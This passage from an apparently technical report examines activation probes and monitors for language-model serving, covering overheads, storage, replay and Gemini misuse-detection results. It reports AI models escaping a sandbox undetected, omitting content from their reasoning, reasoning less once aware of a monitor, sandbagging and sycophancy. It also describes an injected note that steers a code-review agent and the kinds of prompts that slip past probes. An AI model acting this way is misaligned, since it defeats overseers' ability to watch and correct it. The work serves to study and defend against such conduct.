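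More elaborate probes still take little computation. The small neural network inside the Gemini probes has two layers of 100 neurons and would take about 1.7 million operations at this width.

An operator who needs only a few features can also avoid most of the autoencoder's computation. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes LMSM, a system that runs activation monitors inside vLLM. One of its monitors computes only 15 of the 163,840 features in a *transcoder*, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but models what an MLP computes. This works only if each feature can be computed without the others. Some autoencoders keep only the few largest features for each token, so they must compute every feature to find the largest.

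### Why arithmetic is rarely the limit

*TaxBreak* (2026) describes two kinds of work that a server does. During *prefill*, the server processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During *decode*, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time for each request. Operators therefore track the time to the first token and the time per output token.

At each decode step, the accelerator (the graphics processor or similar chip that runs the model) reads the model's weights from its memory. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that is 140 GB, whether the step serves one user or a hundred. Servers batch users together so that one read serves many of them, but the chip still often has spare arithmetic capacity while it waits for memory. A probe adds 16 KB of weights to read. The sparse autoencoder adds about 1 GB, which stays in memory permanently and leaves less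 room for the key-value cache.

Moving activations off the accelerator is slower still. An H100, the Nvidia chip used in most of the tests below, can read more than 3 TB a second from its own memory but can send only about 64 GB a second to the host computer. Yu and colleagues deliberately overloaded this link in a test that ran only prefill, where activations accumulate fastest. Recording at 325 points, including full attention patterns, increased running time by 575 to 726%, and a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. Recording at a small set of points added 13 to 32%.

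The most common obstacle is compiled execution. Each decode step runs many small programs, called kernels, on the accelerator, and launching them one by one takes time. A CUDA graph records the sequence once and replays it with a single command. *DeltaServe* (2026) notes that both vLLM and SGLang, another widely used serving program, rely on this. The gain depends on the hardware. For a 7-billion-parameter model serving one request on an H100, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured a saving of 3 milliseconds per step, or 21%. On the slower L4 chip, the graph made decoding only 3% faster.

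A replayed graph doesn't run Python code, so a server with ordinary PyTorch hooks has to run without the graph and launch each kernel separately. The hook also takes time. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), hooks that modified one layer of a robot-control model added about 31 milliseconds to a 127-millisecond pass on an Nvidia B200. A method that multiplied the activation by a large matrix took almost the same time as one that only added a vector, so nearly all of the delay came from calling the hook.

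Yu and colleagues' DMI-Lib avoids the problem by making the copy part of the graph. A small kernel copies the activation into a ring buffer, a fixed block of accelerator memory that the tool fills and then reuses from the start. A separate thread moves the data to the host while the model continues. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 64 simultaneous requests, this added 5% to the time of a decode step. When the team replaced the ring buffer with Python hooks, the overhead rose to 64%, and 95% of the overhead came from slower computation rather than from moving data.

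### Measured overheads

LMSM copies the activation inside the graph, and a separate kernel then calculates the scores on the accelerator, so very little data moves to the host. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds its measurements into the graph. Its probes check the key-value cache for corruption rather than looking for unsafe behaviour, but the engineering is similar. The table compares these tools with others that copy activations to the host.

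| What the tool does | Model and hardware | Software | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores one layer on the accelerator (Zhang and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, one H100 | vLLM 0.19 | At most 3.6% of throughput |
| The same, for larger models | Qwen3 with 8 to 32 billion parameters, one H100, 32 requests at once | vLLM 0.19 | 0.6–1.4% of throughput |
| The same, through a Python hook | Qwen3-4B, one H100 | vLLM 0.19 without graphs | 51–65% of throughput |
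| Reads the cache at one of 28 layers (Wei and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, one H200 | SGLang 0.5.13 | 0.9% of throughput |
| Reads the cache at all 28 layers | Qwen2.5-7B, one H200 | SGLang 0.5.13 | 10.2% of throughput |
| Copies all layers' hidden states to the host with DMI-Lib (Yu and colleagues) | Three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, one H100 | vLLM 0.17 | Under 10% more time per token, up to 16 requests a second |
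| Copies the same data with Nvidia's debugging interface | Qwen3-4B, one H100, 1 request a second | TensorRT-LLM 1.2 | 9.3 ms per token, against 4.5 ms for plain vLLM |
| Copies the same data with version 0 of vLLM Hook | Three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, one H100, 1 request a second | vLLM 0.17 | 5 to 8 times as long per token |

The last row describes an outdated version of vLLM Hook. Ko and colleagues have since rebuilt it, and version 1, described in November 2026, captures activations inside the graph by default. They report "only a small decoding overhead" but give no figure.

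Measuring one layer on the accelerator therefore reduces throughput by a few per cent at most, while measuring all 28 layers of a small model reduced it by about 10%. Copying every layer to the host can add less than 10% to the time per token under light load. All these results come from models smaller than the 70-billion-parameter example. The percentages should fall as models grow, because a layer's activations increase in proportion to its width, while its weights increase roughly with the square of its width. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, although they used made-up monitor parameters for the larger models because they were measuring only overhead.

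Recording can also cause delays that some users notice but that average throughput doesn't reflect. Wei and colleagues tested their probes without CUDA graphs at two sampling rates. Reading one call in 64 reduced throughput by 4% and raised the 99th percentile of time to first token by 11%, both within measurement noise. Reading one call in 16 reduced throughput by 20% but raised the 99th percentile by 141%.

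Writing the data to disk added about 5% to the running time of Yu and colleagues' tool in a small-scale test. A run of 640 requests to Qwen3-4B took 384 seconds without a database and 403 seconds with one on disk.

### Many users and several chips

Batching also makes it harder to track which activations belong to which request. The activations of all current requests arrive as rows of one array, and a request can change rows whenever another one finishes. Zhang and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks rows instead of requests and doesn't clear its memory when a new request arrives. These faults changed 904 of 1,704 decisions. The faulty monitor released answers to 878 requests that the correct version had refused, all from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts. When the monitor tracked activations by request, none of 37,488 test runs mixed up two requests. An archive of activations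 also needs to track them by request, because a misfiled record would be treated as evidence about the wrong user.

Caching creates gaps in the record. When many prompts begin with the same long instructions, the server computes the key-value cache for those instructions once and reuses it, so later requests produce no activations for those tokens. LMSM works around this by reading the prompt only at its last token, which the server always computes. A monitor that needs activations from every token would have to save its own partial result along with the cache.

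The 70-billion-parameter model's 140 GB of weights don't fit on an 80 GB H100, so the operator has to split the model across chips, and some activations then exist only in pieces. In *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026), each of two H100s saved its own share of the attention vectors, and the researchers joined the shares afterwards. DMI-Lib gives every chip its own buffer and labels each piece, which added 1.7 to 3.3% to the running time of Qwen3-14B on several chips. LMSM doesn't yet support split models, so its low overheads haven't been shown for a 70-billion-parameter model.

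### Updating an attention probe token by token

An attention probe takes a weighted average over all tokens, which might seem to require going back over the whole text whenever a new token arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. Write a(j) for the weight exp(q·y(j)) of token j, and u(j) for its value v·y(j). For each head, the monitor keeps only the current average A and the total weight so far, Z. When token n + 1 arrives, it computes

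Z(n+1) = Z(n) + a(n+1)

β = a(n+1) / Z(n+1)

A(n+1) = A(n) + β·(u(n+1) − A(n))

β is the new token's share of the total weight, and the average moves that fraction of the way to the new value. Suppose three ordinary tokens each have a weight of 1 and a value of −1, so the total weight Z is 3 and the average A is −1. A suspicious token then arrives with a weight of 20 and a value of 3. Now Z = 23, β = 20/23 = 0.87, and A = −1 + 0.87 × 4 = 2.48. Averaging all four tokens from scratch also gives (−3 + 60)/23 = 2.48.

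In practice the monitor stores the logarithm of Z, because the exponentials can become too large for the computer to represent. It can discard each activation as soon as it has updated the two numbers, so memory use stays constant however long the text is. For rolling means, the monitor also keeps the weights and values of the last ten tokens and the highest mean so far. The method works because q is fixed after training. A probe with several layers of attention would still need information from earlier tokens.

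### Why training on long inputs cost 22 times as much

This shortcut doesn't work for training a probe, because training goes over the same examples many times while the probe's weights change, so the activations have to remain available. For short prompts, Kramár and colleagues loaded all the activations into memory once and used the full set at each of 1,000 training steps.

The activations for a whole training set don't fit in an accelerator's memory when prompts run to a million tokens. At a width of 8,192, one layer's activations for one such prompt take 16 GB, so an 80 GB chip could hold only four. The team had to build a loading system that continually moved data in smaller batches between the host and Google's TPU accelerators. Training cost 22 times as much as on short prompts, even though the loading system made accelerator use about five times as efficient.

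The extra resources needed to train on long prompts improved accuracy only slightly. An attention probe trained on long prompts had a weighted test error of 2.38%, a measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The best AlphaEvolve design, trained only on short prompts, had an error of 2.53%, and the chosen rolling-means probe had 2.64%. A better rule for combining tokens therefore gives similar accuracy with fewer resources, which especially helps an operator who has to retrain probes with each new model.

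### When the check runs

A probe that checks the prompt adds almost no delay of its own. If it reads layer 40 of an 80-layer model, its score is available halfway through the forward pass. The user waits longer only if the score triggers a slower monitor, and a cascade can limit this to a small share of requests.

A system that checks the answer must either delay the text or release it unchecked. One LMSM monitor decides after 64 tokens of the answer. Holding the text back until then would take about 0.45 seconds at the 7 milliseconds per token that Yu and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B. LMSM currently holds the text back until the whole answer is complete, so at that speed a user would wait seven seconds for 1,000 tokens instead of seeing them appear gradually. None of the throughput figures above include this delay.

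LMSM can instead check after every token, and in tests this version typically intervened at token 14. An operator can send each token to the user as soon as the monitor clears it, but can't take back tokens already sent if the monitor flags a later one. Checking every token also covers answers shorter than 64 tokens, which would otherwise end before the check.

A check run after the conversation adds no delay and can wait until the servers are less busy. It can use methods that are too slow for live traffic, such as NLA descriptions, but it can't stop the answer. A text monitor that reads the finished answer before its release can block the answer but delays it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Meta's Llama Guard 3, a monitor of this type, added 9.6% to the total time, compared with 3.7% for the LMSM monitor that decides at token 64.

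### Ways to store less

An operator who wants more than scores can reduce the volume in several ways. The table applies them to the billion-token service.

| What the operator keeps | Data per day | What is missing later |
|---|---|---|
| All 80 layers, every token | 1.3 PB | Nothing from the residual stream |
| One layer, every token | 16 TB | The other 79 layers |
| One layer in 8-bit numbers | 8 TB | Some precision |
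| All layers, for the 1 conversation in 1,000 that raises an alarm | 1.3 TB | Harm that no monitor noticed |
| The 32 strongest features of one layer | 128 GB | Anything the features don't represent |
| One layer, for 1 request in 1,000 at random | 16 GB | 99.9% of requests |
| The transcript as token numbers | 4 GB | Activations, until someone runs a replay |

Storing 32 autoencoder features per token takes 128 bytes, assuming two bytes for each feature's index and two for its strength. This is the least storage of any option that records more than a score or the text for every token. However, the autoencoder has to be chosen in advance, and an investigator can't recover the original activation exactly from 32 features.

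Eight-bit storage is a safer form of compression but only halves the data volume. When Wei and colleagues rounded one large model's compressed attention memory to 8-bit integers, the error was about 0.6% of the vectors' length. Residual-stream activations may behave differently, so an operator should check that rounding does not distort probe scores.

To save activations only when the monitor raises an alarm, the system keeps the most recent ones in a rolling buffer in memory, overwriting the oldest, and writes the buffer to disk when an alarm occurs. For 1,000 simultaneous conversations, a buffer of the last 1,000 tokens of each would take 16 GB of host memory for one layer, or 1.3 TB for all layers. This works when a probe triggers an alarm and an investigator wants to know what led up to it. It fails if the first sign of trouble is a complaint the next day, because the buffer no longer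 holds the conversation's activations.

### Replay from the transcript

Researchers can answer questions that arise later by replaying saved text through the model, without an archive of activations. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) follows the usual procedure. The researchers generated answers with vLLM, saved the text, and later ran each prompt and answer together through the model once to collect the residual stream. One pass is enough because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The model can process all the tokens in parallel, as in prefill, because they are already known.

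Storing every layer's activations for a 10,000-token conversation takes 13 GB, while storing only its token IDs takes 40 KB. Regenerating the activations by replaying those tokens through the model needs about 1.4 quadrillion operations, or 3.5 seconds on hardware that sustains 400 trillion a second. Replaying one conversation in a thousand would add roughly 0.1% to the service's computation, and replaying all of them would roughly double it. Storing activations is better when researchers use the same data repeatedly. Kramár and colleagues keep single-layer activations on disk so that they can try many probe designs quickly, but they note that another team, which trains probes on many layers at once, recommends regenerating them.

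A replay needs the same weights, including any fine-tuning and any reduction in numerical precision. Archiving a version of the example model takes 140 GB, less than 1% of the storage one layer's activations take in a day. The replay also needs the exact tokens. The text on the user's screen is not enough, because the model may also have read system instructions, markers between turns, tool outputs and hidden reasoning, and the same text can sometimes be divided into tokens in more than one way. Legal limits on keeping transcripts may rule out replay.

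Values recomputed from recorded tokens also have to be nearly identical to the originals. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors trained on live key-value caches with monitors trained on rebuilt caches. Over five training runs on Qwen3-14B, the two performed almost identically. But the conditions were favourable, because the team processed one request at a time, kept the software versions and numerical precision fixed, and studied single-token answers.

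A busy server is less predictable, because the other requests in a batch can slightly change how the accelerator rounds its results. When Zhang and colleagues submitted 852 prompts twice under normal batching, their probe monitors' decisions differed on 0.8 to 6.3% of the pairs. Some decisions probably differed because rounding changed the text the model wrote, which replaying recorded tokens would avoid. With a vLLM mode that removes the effect of batching, all 5,964 pairs agreed, but processing was slower. Operators who rely on replay could also log the live monitor's scores, which adds only 4 GB a day for one probe, so that an investigator can check whether the replay reproduces them.

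## Whether internal states reveal more than the transcript

Replay works because the tokens and the weights together determine the activations, so activations contain no information beyond what those two provide. Reading activations could still reveal something a monitor would miss in the transcript, because real monitors have limited computing power and usually lack the model's weights. The first reason to read internals is that the text transcript monitors rely on may be getting less informative.

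### How much written reasoning gives away

Many current models write working notes, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended investing in monitors that read these notes for signs of an intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) found that monitors that read the notes outperformed monitors that read only a model's actions, and that longer notes were usually easier to monitor. But the notes may omit steps that led to the answer.

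The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests frontier models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight is likely to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) adds test results. Many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

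One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests reached at most about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the institute's figure as 30 minutes, and its own rough estimate, from a broader set of tasks, is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A model that can work out more without writing it down could also do more planning that a transcript monitor would miss.

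AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. The report has no data on how often models leave things out in ordinary use, without explicit instructions to do so.

AISI had models try to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for a newer model that AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos refused, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of its runs there would have ended in an undetected escape.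 AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

Models also seem to notice that someone may be watching. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew about a monitor, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

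The developers' own research supports this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two proxies for monitorability, how well a model reasons without a written chain of thought and how well it controls what its chain of thought contains. Base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control over its contents. According to the GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. OpenAI concludes in the card that such models could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes mostly from tests that told the model to try.

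The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a further training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage improved monitorability in all three test models whose reasoning other training had made less readable. But AISI currently sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own. Its findings make a second source of evidence more valuable, but they cover only monitors that read text and actions, so they can't establish that activations would have caught what those monitors missed.

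### The information argument

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an audit of whether probe scores make usable alarms, states the theoretical objection in one line:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Y is the outcome a monitor tries to predict, such as whether an agent will delete a user's files. O is everything observable when the monitor has to decide. For the argument to work, O must include every token the model has processed, including system instructions, tool outputs and hidden reasoning. A is the activations, which the model computes from O with fixed weights θ, so A = f_θ(O). The letter I stands for mutual information, and the bar means "given". The whole expression is the average amount that learning A would reduce the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. Using entropy H as the measure of uncertainty,

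I(Y; A | O) = H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, A)

The proof takes four steps.

1. Fix one particular input, O = o. The weights are fixed too, so the activations can take only one value, f_θ(o).
2. Learning that A = f_θ(o) therefore rules out nothing that was still possible once O = o was known. The probability of Y stays the same: P(Y | O = o, A = f_θ(o)) = P(Y | O = o).
3. If the probabilities are the same, so is the entropy. This holds for every possible input, so it holds on average, and H(Y | O, A) = H(Y | O).
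4. The difference between the two entropies is zero.

After a certain transcript, an agent might have a 30% chance of deleting the files because the model samples its next token at random. The entropy of the outcome is then −0.3·log 0.3 − 0.7·log 0.7, or about 0.61 nats. Someone who also reads the activations may be able to see the 30% probability directly, but they still can't tell which way the sampling will go, so the entropy remains 0.61 nats.

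The same reasoning applies to alarms. Any rule h that turns activations into an alarm also defines a rule for the text, which runs the model on the text and then applies h, because h(A) = h(f_θ(O)). A monitor that reads O can therefore always do at least as well as one that reads A, provided there is no limit on the rules it may use. It may do better, since activations at a few layers and tokens can lose details that the text retains.

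### Why a probe can still help

A text monitor that ran its own copy of the target model would satisfy the theorem, but it would also be an activation monitor. Ordinary text monitors are more limited.

One limit of the theorem is that it ignores the computation needed to interpret the text. For example, a user might write a harmful request in a cipher. The text determines what the request means, but a small transcript monitor may be unable to decode it. If the target model decodes the cipher while answering, its middle layers may represent the meaning in a form that a linear probe can detect with a few thousand multiplications. AISI's mathematics test suggests how much work decoding could involve, since a reader of the text would have to repeat whatever Astra had worked out without writing it down.

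A probe probably also needs less training data than a simple text classifier, because it uses representations that the target model learned from an enormous amount of text. The Gemini probes needed only a few thousand labelled examples. The advantage should be smaller over a transcript monitor that is itself a large language model, since that monitor has good representations of its own. Gao points out that this kind of claim needs direct evidence, such as accuracy measured at several training set sizes.

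The theorem also treats the weights as fixed, but an outside reader may not know what they contain. Suppose two versions of an agent are equally likely to be the one in service, and after a certain transcript one always deletes the files and the other never does. A reader with only the transcript sees a 50% chance of deletion, which is an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the activations differ between the versions, reading them reduces that entropy to zero. The activations add information even though the transcript is complete, because the reader doesn't know which weights are running. The model copies described earlier, which each hinted at a different secret word, are a real example.

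Finally, in practice a monitor often sees only part of the transcript. One that reads only actions, like the monitor in AISI's sandbox test, can't see the reasoning that preceded them. Activations could supply some of the missing information, but so could the reasoning text, which is simpler to provide if the operator has it. Gao's rule is that anyone who claims activations have an advantage must state what the text monitor wasn't allowed to read.

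### The original run against near copies

The theorem doesn't establish how much a realistic monitor gains from a model's original computations. Oldfield and colleagues designed two tasks to measure this gain. Both build on a test that Guan and colleagues introduced, in which researchers change one thing in the input and see whether the model's answer changes.

The first task concerns *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user. The model reads an anecdote from an online forum and answers whether its author was in the wrong, A for yes or B for no. The user adds a hint, such as saying they think the author is in the wrong. The researchers also ask the same question without the hint. They keep only the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, so the model agrees with the user in every case the monitor is given. The monitor has to determine whether the model would have given the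 same answer without the hint.

In the second task, an agent reviews a proposed code change. The tool that fetches the code also returns a planted note, which says that a human reviewer has already approved the change and tells the agent to accept it. The monitor has to identify which of the accepted changes the agent would have rejected without the note.

The monitor is a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to the target model. It switches on only after the interaction has ended, so it can't affect the answer. It reads the key-value cache of the whole conversation, so nobody has to guess which layer or token matters, and outputs yes or no to a question such as "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" To check that the adapter could read a purely internal signal, the team randomly either added a random vector to the residual stream of Qwen3-14B or subtracted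 it. The trained monitors could identify which had been done, even though the text gave no clue. The theorem doesn't apply to that check, because the activations were no longer a function of the text and weights alone.

The team then trained separate monitors on the original run and on three altered versions of it. Every monitor had to predict what happened in the original run.

- *Paraphrased*: another model rewords the anecdote or the agent's instructions, and the tool's output arrives in a different format.
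- *Serialised*: the original wording stays the same, but the whole exchange appears inside a single user message.
- *System-prompted*: wording and turns both stay the same, but an added instruction tells the model that it is reading a replay.

The table shows mean AUROC over five training runs. The logit margin here is the difference in log-probability between the two possible answers, taken from the original run with no training.

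| Task and model | Original | Serialised | System-prompted | Paraphrased | Logit margin | Lead over best altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.010 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-4-12B | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.004 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-4-31B | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.009 |
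| Code review, Qwen3-14B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.011 |
| Code review, Gemma-4-12B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.009 |

Monitors trained on the original run scored higher than all three altered versions in every row, but they beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. A lead of 0.014 means ranking about 1.4 more pairs in every 100 correctly, which isn't trivial when the best altered version for Qwen3-32B got only about four pairs in 100 wrong. In five rows, the 95% confidence intervals for the lead over all three altered versions lie above zero. In the remaining row, Gemma-4-12B on the sycophancy task, the intervals for the lead over the serialised and system-prompted versions include zero.

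Rewording the text reduced monitor performance far more than reformatting it. On the sycophancy task, the paraphrased monitors scored 0.07 to 0.10 below the original, while the two versions that kept the exact text scored at most about 0.02 below it. Most of the useful signal therefore seems to come from running the exact text through the same weights, and little from the context in which the model first read it. An investigator who replays a transcript with an added system prompt or different turn markers should lose only a little accuracy.

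The original run mattered more in borderline cases. For 13 to 17% of the sycophancy test examples, rewording the anecdote changed the correct label, because the model's answer without the hint differed between the two wordings. Every predictor did worse on these examples, but monitors trained on the original run did best for all four models, often with a comparatively large lead. The logit margin was much less reliable, with an AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the remaining examples. A model whose answer depends on small changes of wording is hard to predict from the general sense of a text, which may be why its own computations help most there, though Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know the reason.

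In a further test on Qwen3-14B, the monitor observed the model answering without a hint, then received the hint and predicted whether it would have changed the answer. Original activations helped here as well, so the advantage doesn't depend on observing the model while the hint is influencing it. Asking a model the monitor's question without any training worked poorly by comparison, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.80 on the sycophancy task and close to chance on code review.

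All of these monitors, including those on the altered versions, read the target model's own activations. The experiment therefore measures the value of the original run. It doesn't test a separate model that reads only the transcript, which could do better or worse than any of these monitors. The targets were medium-sized models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, that answered with a single token and had written reasoning turned off. The code-review results cover only the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly everything. The logit margin is particularly suited to a choice between two tokens and has no obvious equivalent for a plan that develops over hours of agent work.

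Nobody had trained or told these models to hide anything, either. A model that gives a sycophantic answer isn't trying to evade the monitor, whereas the main worry about transcripts is that a model will conceal its purpose. Reward hacks, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, are closer to that worry, and transcript monitors have missed some of them.

### Comparisons with text alone

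Oldfield and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that compared activations with text more directly and found no advantage for activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues found that text-only baselines did just as well on tests of factual recall as methods that translate activations into words. That result is easy to explain, since a capable reader can often answer a factual question from the prompt alone. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues used a task that should suit activations better, predicting whether a change to the input would change a model's answer. They also found no gain from methods with access to activations.

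A third study, *Masked by Consensus* by Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. In one experiment, the probes still performed well when the model was given only a description of the nouns and entities in the question. They may have been responding to the question's subject, which a text monitor could also detect. But on questions that only one of two models answered correctly, the study found differences between probes on a model's own activations and probes on the other model's. Like the borderline sycophancy cases, this suggests that averages hide the examples where internal access matters.

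However, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues found in 2025 that some models, after training, could explain their own activations better than other models could, and needed less training data. Gao reports that activation monitors substantially improved detection over particular text-based predictors at low false alarm rates in two settings, though a stronger transcript monitor might close the gap.

Evidence on concealment is more limited. *Rogue AI agents* describes earlier AISI work on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes trained to detect deception did well, while a text monitor given no examples did worse as the tasks got harder. The probes also did worse in later experiments with larger models, harder tasks and models built to misbehave.

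## Experiments on detecting misuse

A model must interpret a request for help with a cyberattack before it can answer, so its activations are a natural place to look for misuse. Detection is difficult in live traffic because almost all requests are harmless, some harmless ones closely resemble attacks, and users write prompts unlike anything in a training set. A useful experiment therefore tests a probe on unfamiliar prompts and compares it with a language model that reads the same text.

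### How Google tested probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues ran such an experiment on prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their 3,175 training examples were 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short ordinary prompts and 41 attacks that developed over several turns. The training data included hard negatives, but the paper's breakdown doesn't count them separately. The probes read only the prompts, not Gemini's answers.

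The team deliberately made the test data different from the training data. The ordinary prompts in training came from one Google product, while those in the test came from another and all concerned coding. The test also included three kinds of prompt that were absent from training: very long prompts, many of them close to Gemini's limit; known jailbreaks; and "automated red-team" prompts, which are attack requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to be harder to recognise. A language model checked that Gemini's answers to the rewritten prompts were still harmful, so missing one counts as a real failure.

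Training starts from random weights, so results vary from run to run. The team trained each design 100 times, then used a separate validation set to pick the run with the lowest error and to choose the alarm threshold. The choice of design mattered much more than the choice of run. In a typical run, the best design had an error of 2.5% and the mean linear probe 6.4%, while picking the best of 100 runs typically lowered the error by 0.3 percentage points.

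The error measure combines nine test sets. The published totals correspond to

weighted error = (5·M + 2·H + 50·F) / 57

where M is the average share of attacks missed over five sets, H is the average false positive rate over two sets of hard negatives, and F is the average false positive rate over two sets of ordinary traffic. A false alarm on ordinary traffic therefore weighs ten times as much as a missed attack. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because attacks are rare and an operator wants almost never to flag an ordinary user. For the rolling-means probe that the team selected, M is 16.5%, H is 9.1% and F is 0.97%, which gives (82.7 + 18.2 + 48.3)/57, or about 2.6%.

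### What the probes caught and missed

The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a transcript monitor, which received each prompt along with instructions for classifying it.

| Test set | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False positive rate* | | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
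| Ordinary very long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 6.6% | 19.7% |
| *Share of attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 32.1% | 13.5% |
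| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-team prompts | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| **Weighted error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.53% | 2.04% |

Combining token scores differently largely solved the problem of long prompts, where the selected probe missed 3% of attacks, fewer than Flash. The change did little for the rewritten prompts, where the probe missed 42%, about twice as many as Flash. The probe also missed about twice as many attacks as Flash when the attacks developed over several turns.

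Flash wrongly flagged harmless security work more often than the selected probe did, with about twice the false positive rate on single questions. The result for whole conversations is less certain because the set probably contained only 61 of them, given that every percentage in that row is a multiple of 1/61. Each conversation therefore shifts the rate by 1.6 points.

The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. The probe's extra misses and its extra false alarms on ordinary traffic each added about 0.4 percentage points to the difference, and its better handling of security questions reduced it by about 0.3. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

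In Kramár and colleagues' results table, a variant of the rolling-means probe that takes the highest-scoring tokens at test time has an error of 2.50%. This is better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (3.71%) but worse than both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). The paper's text overstates the result, saying that this variant outperforms all the language models.

The ranking also depends on the weights. An appendix repeats the comparison with a weight of 1 instead of 5 on missed attacks. The selected design then has an error of 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Flash, but its stricter threshold misses 70% of the red-team prompts. The team had used these weights earlier in the project and abandoned them because the miss rates were so high. An operator more concerned about bothering ordinary users than about determined attackers might still prefer the probe under those weights.

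The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the team tuned each probe's threshold to the error measure, while Flash only answered yes or no. None of eight alternative prompts improved both of Flash's error rates. The leading probe designs were too close to rank. When the team resampled its training runs, the selected design beat the AlphaEvolve one 51% of the time, though it beat the linear probes every time.

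Every method in the study missed some adversarial prompts. One probe missed 0.8% of the known jailbreaks and 4% of the red-team prompts, but it flagged 44% of the very long harmless prompts, which would make it unusable. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

### A probe with two thresholds

A single threshold forces the probe to decide every case, including those where its score says little. Kramár and colleagues' cascade uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and sends the cases between them to a language model:

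- if the score is at or below τ₁, the prompt passes;
- if the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides;
- if the score is at or above τ₂, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose 10,000 prompts arrive, 100 of them harmful, and the thresholds are −1 and 2. The numbers here are invented.

| Probe score | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or below | 9,712 | 6 | Pass |
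| Between −1 and 2 | 180 | 20 | The language model decides |
| 2 or above | 8 | 74 | Alarm |

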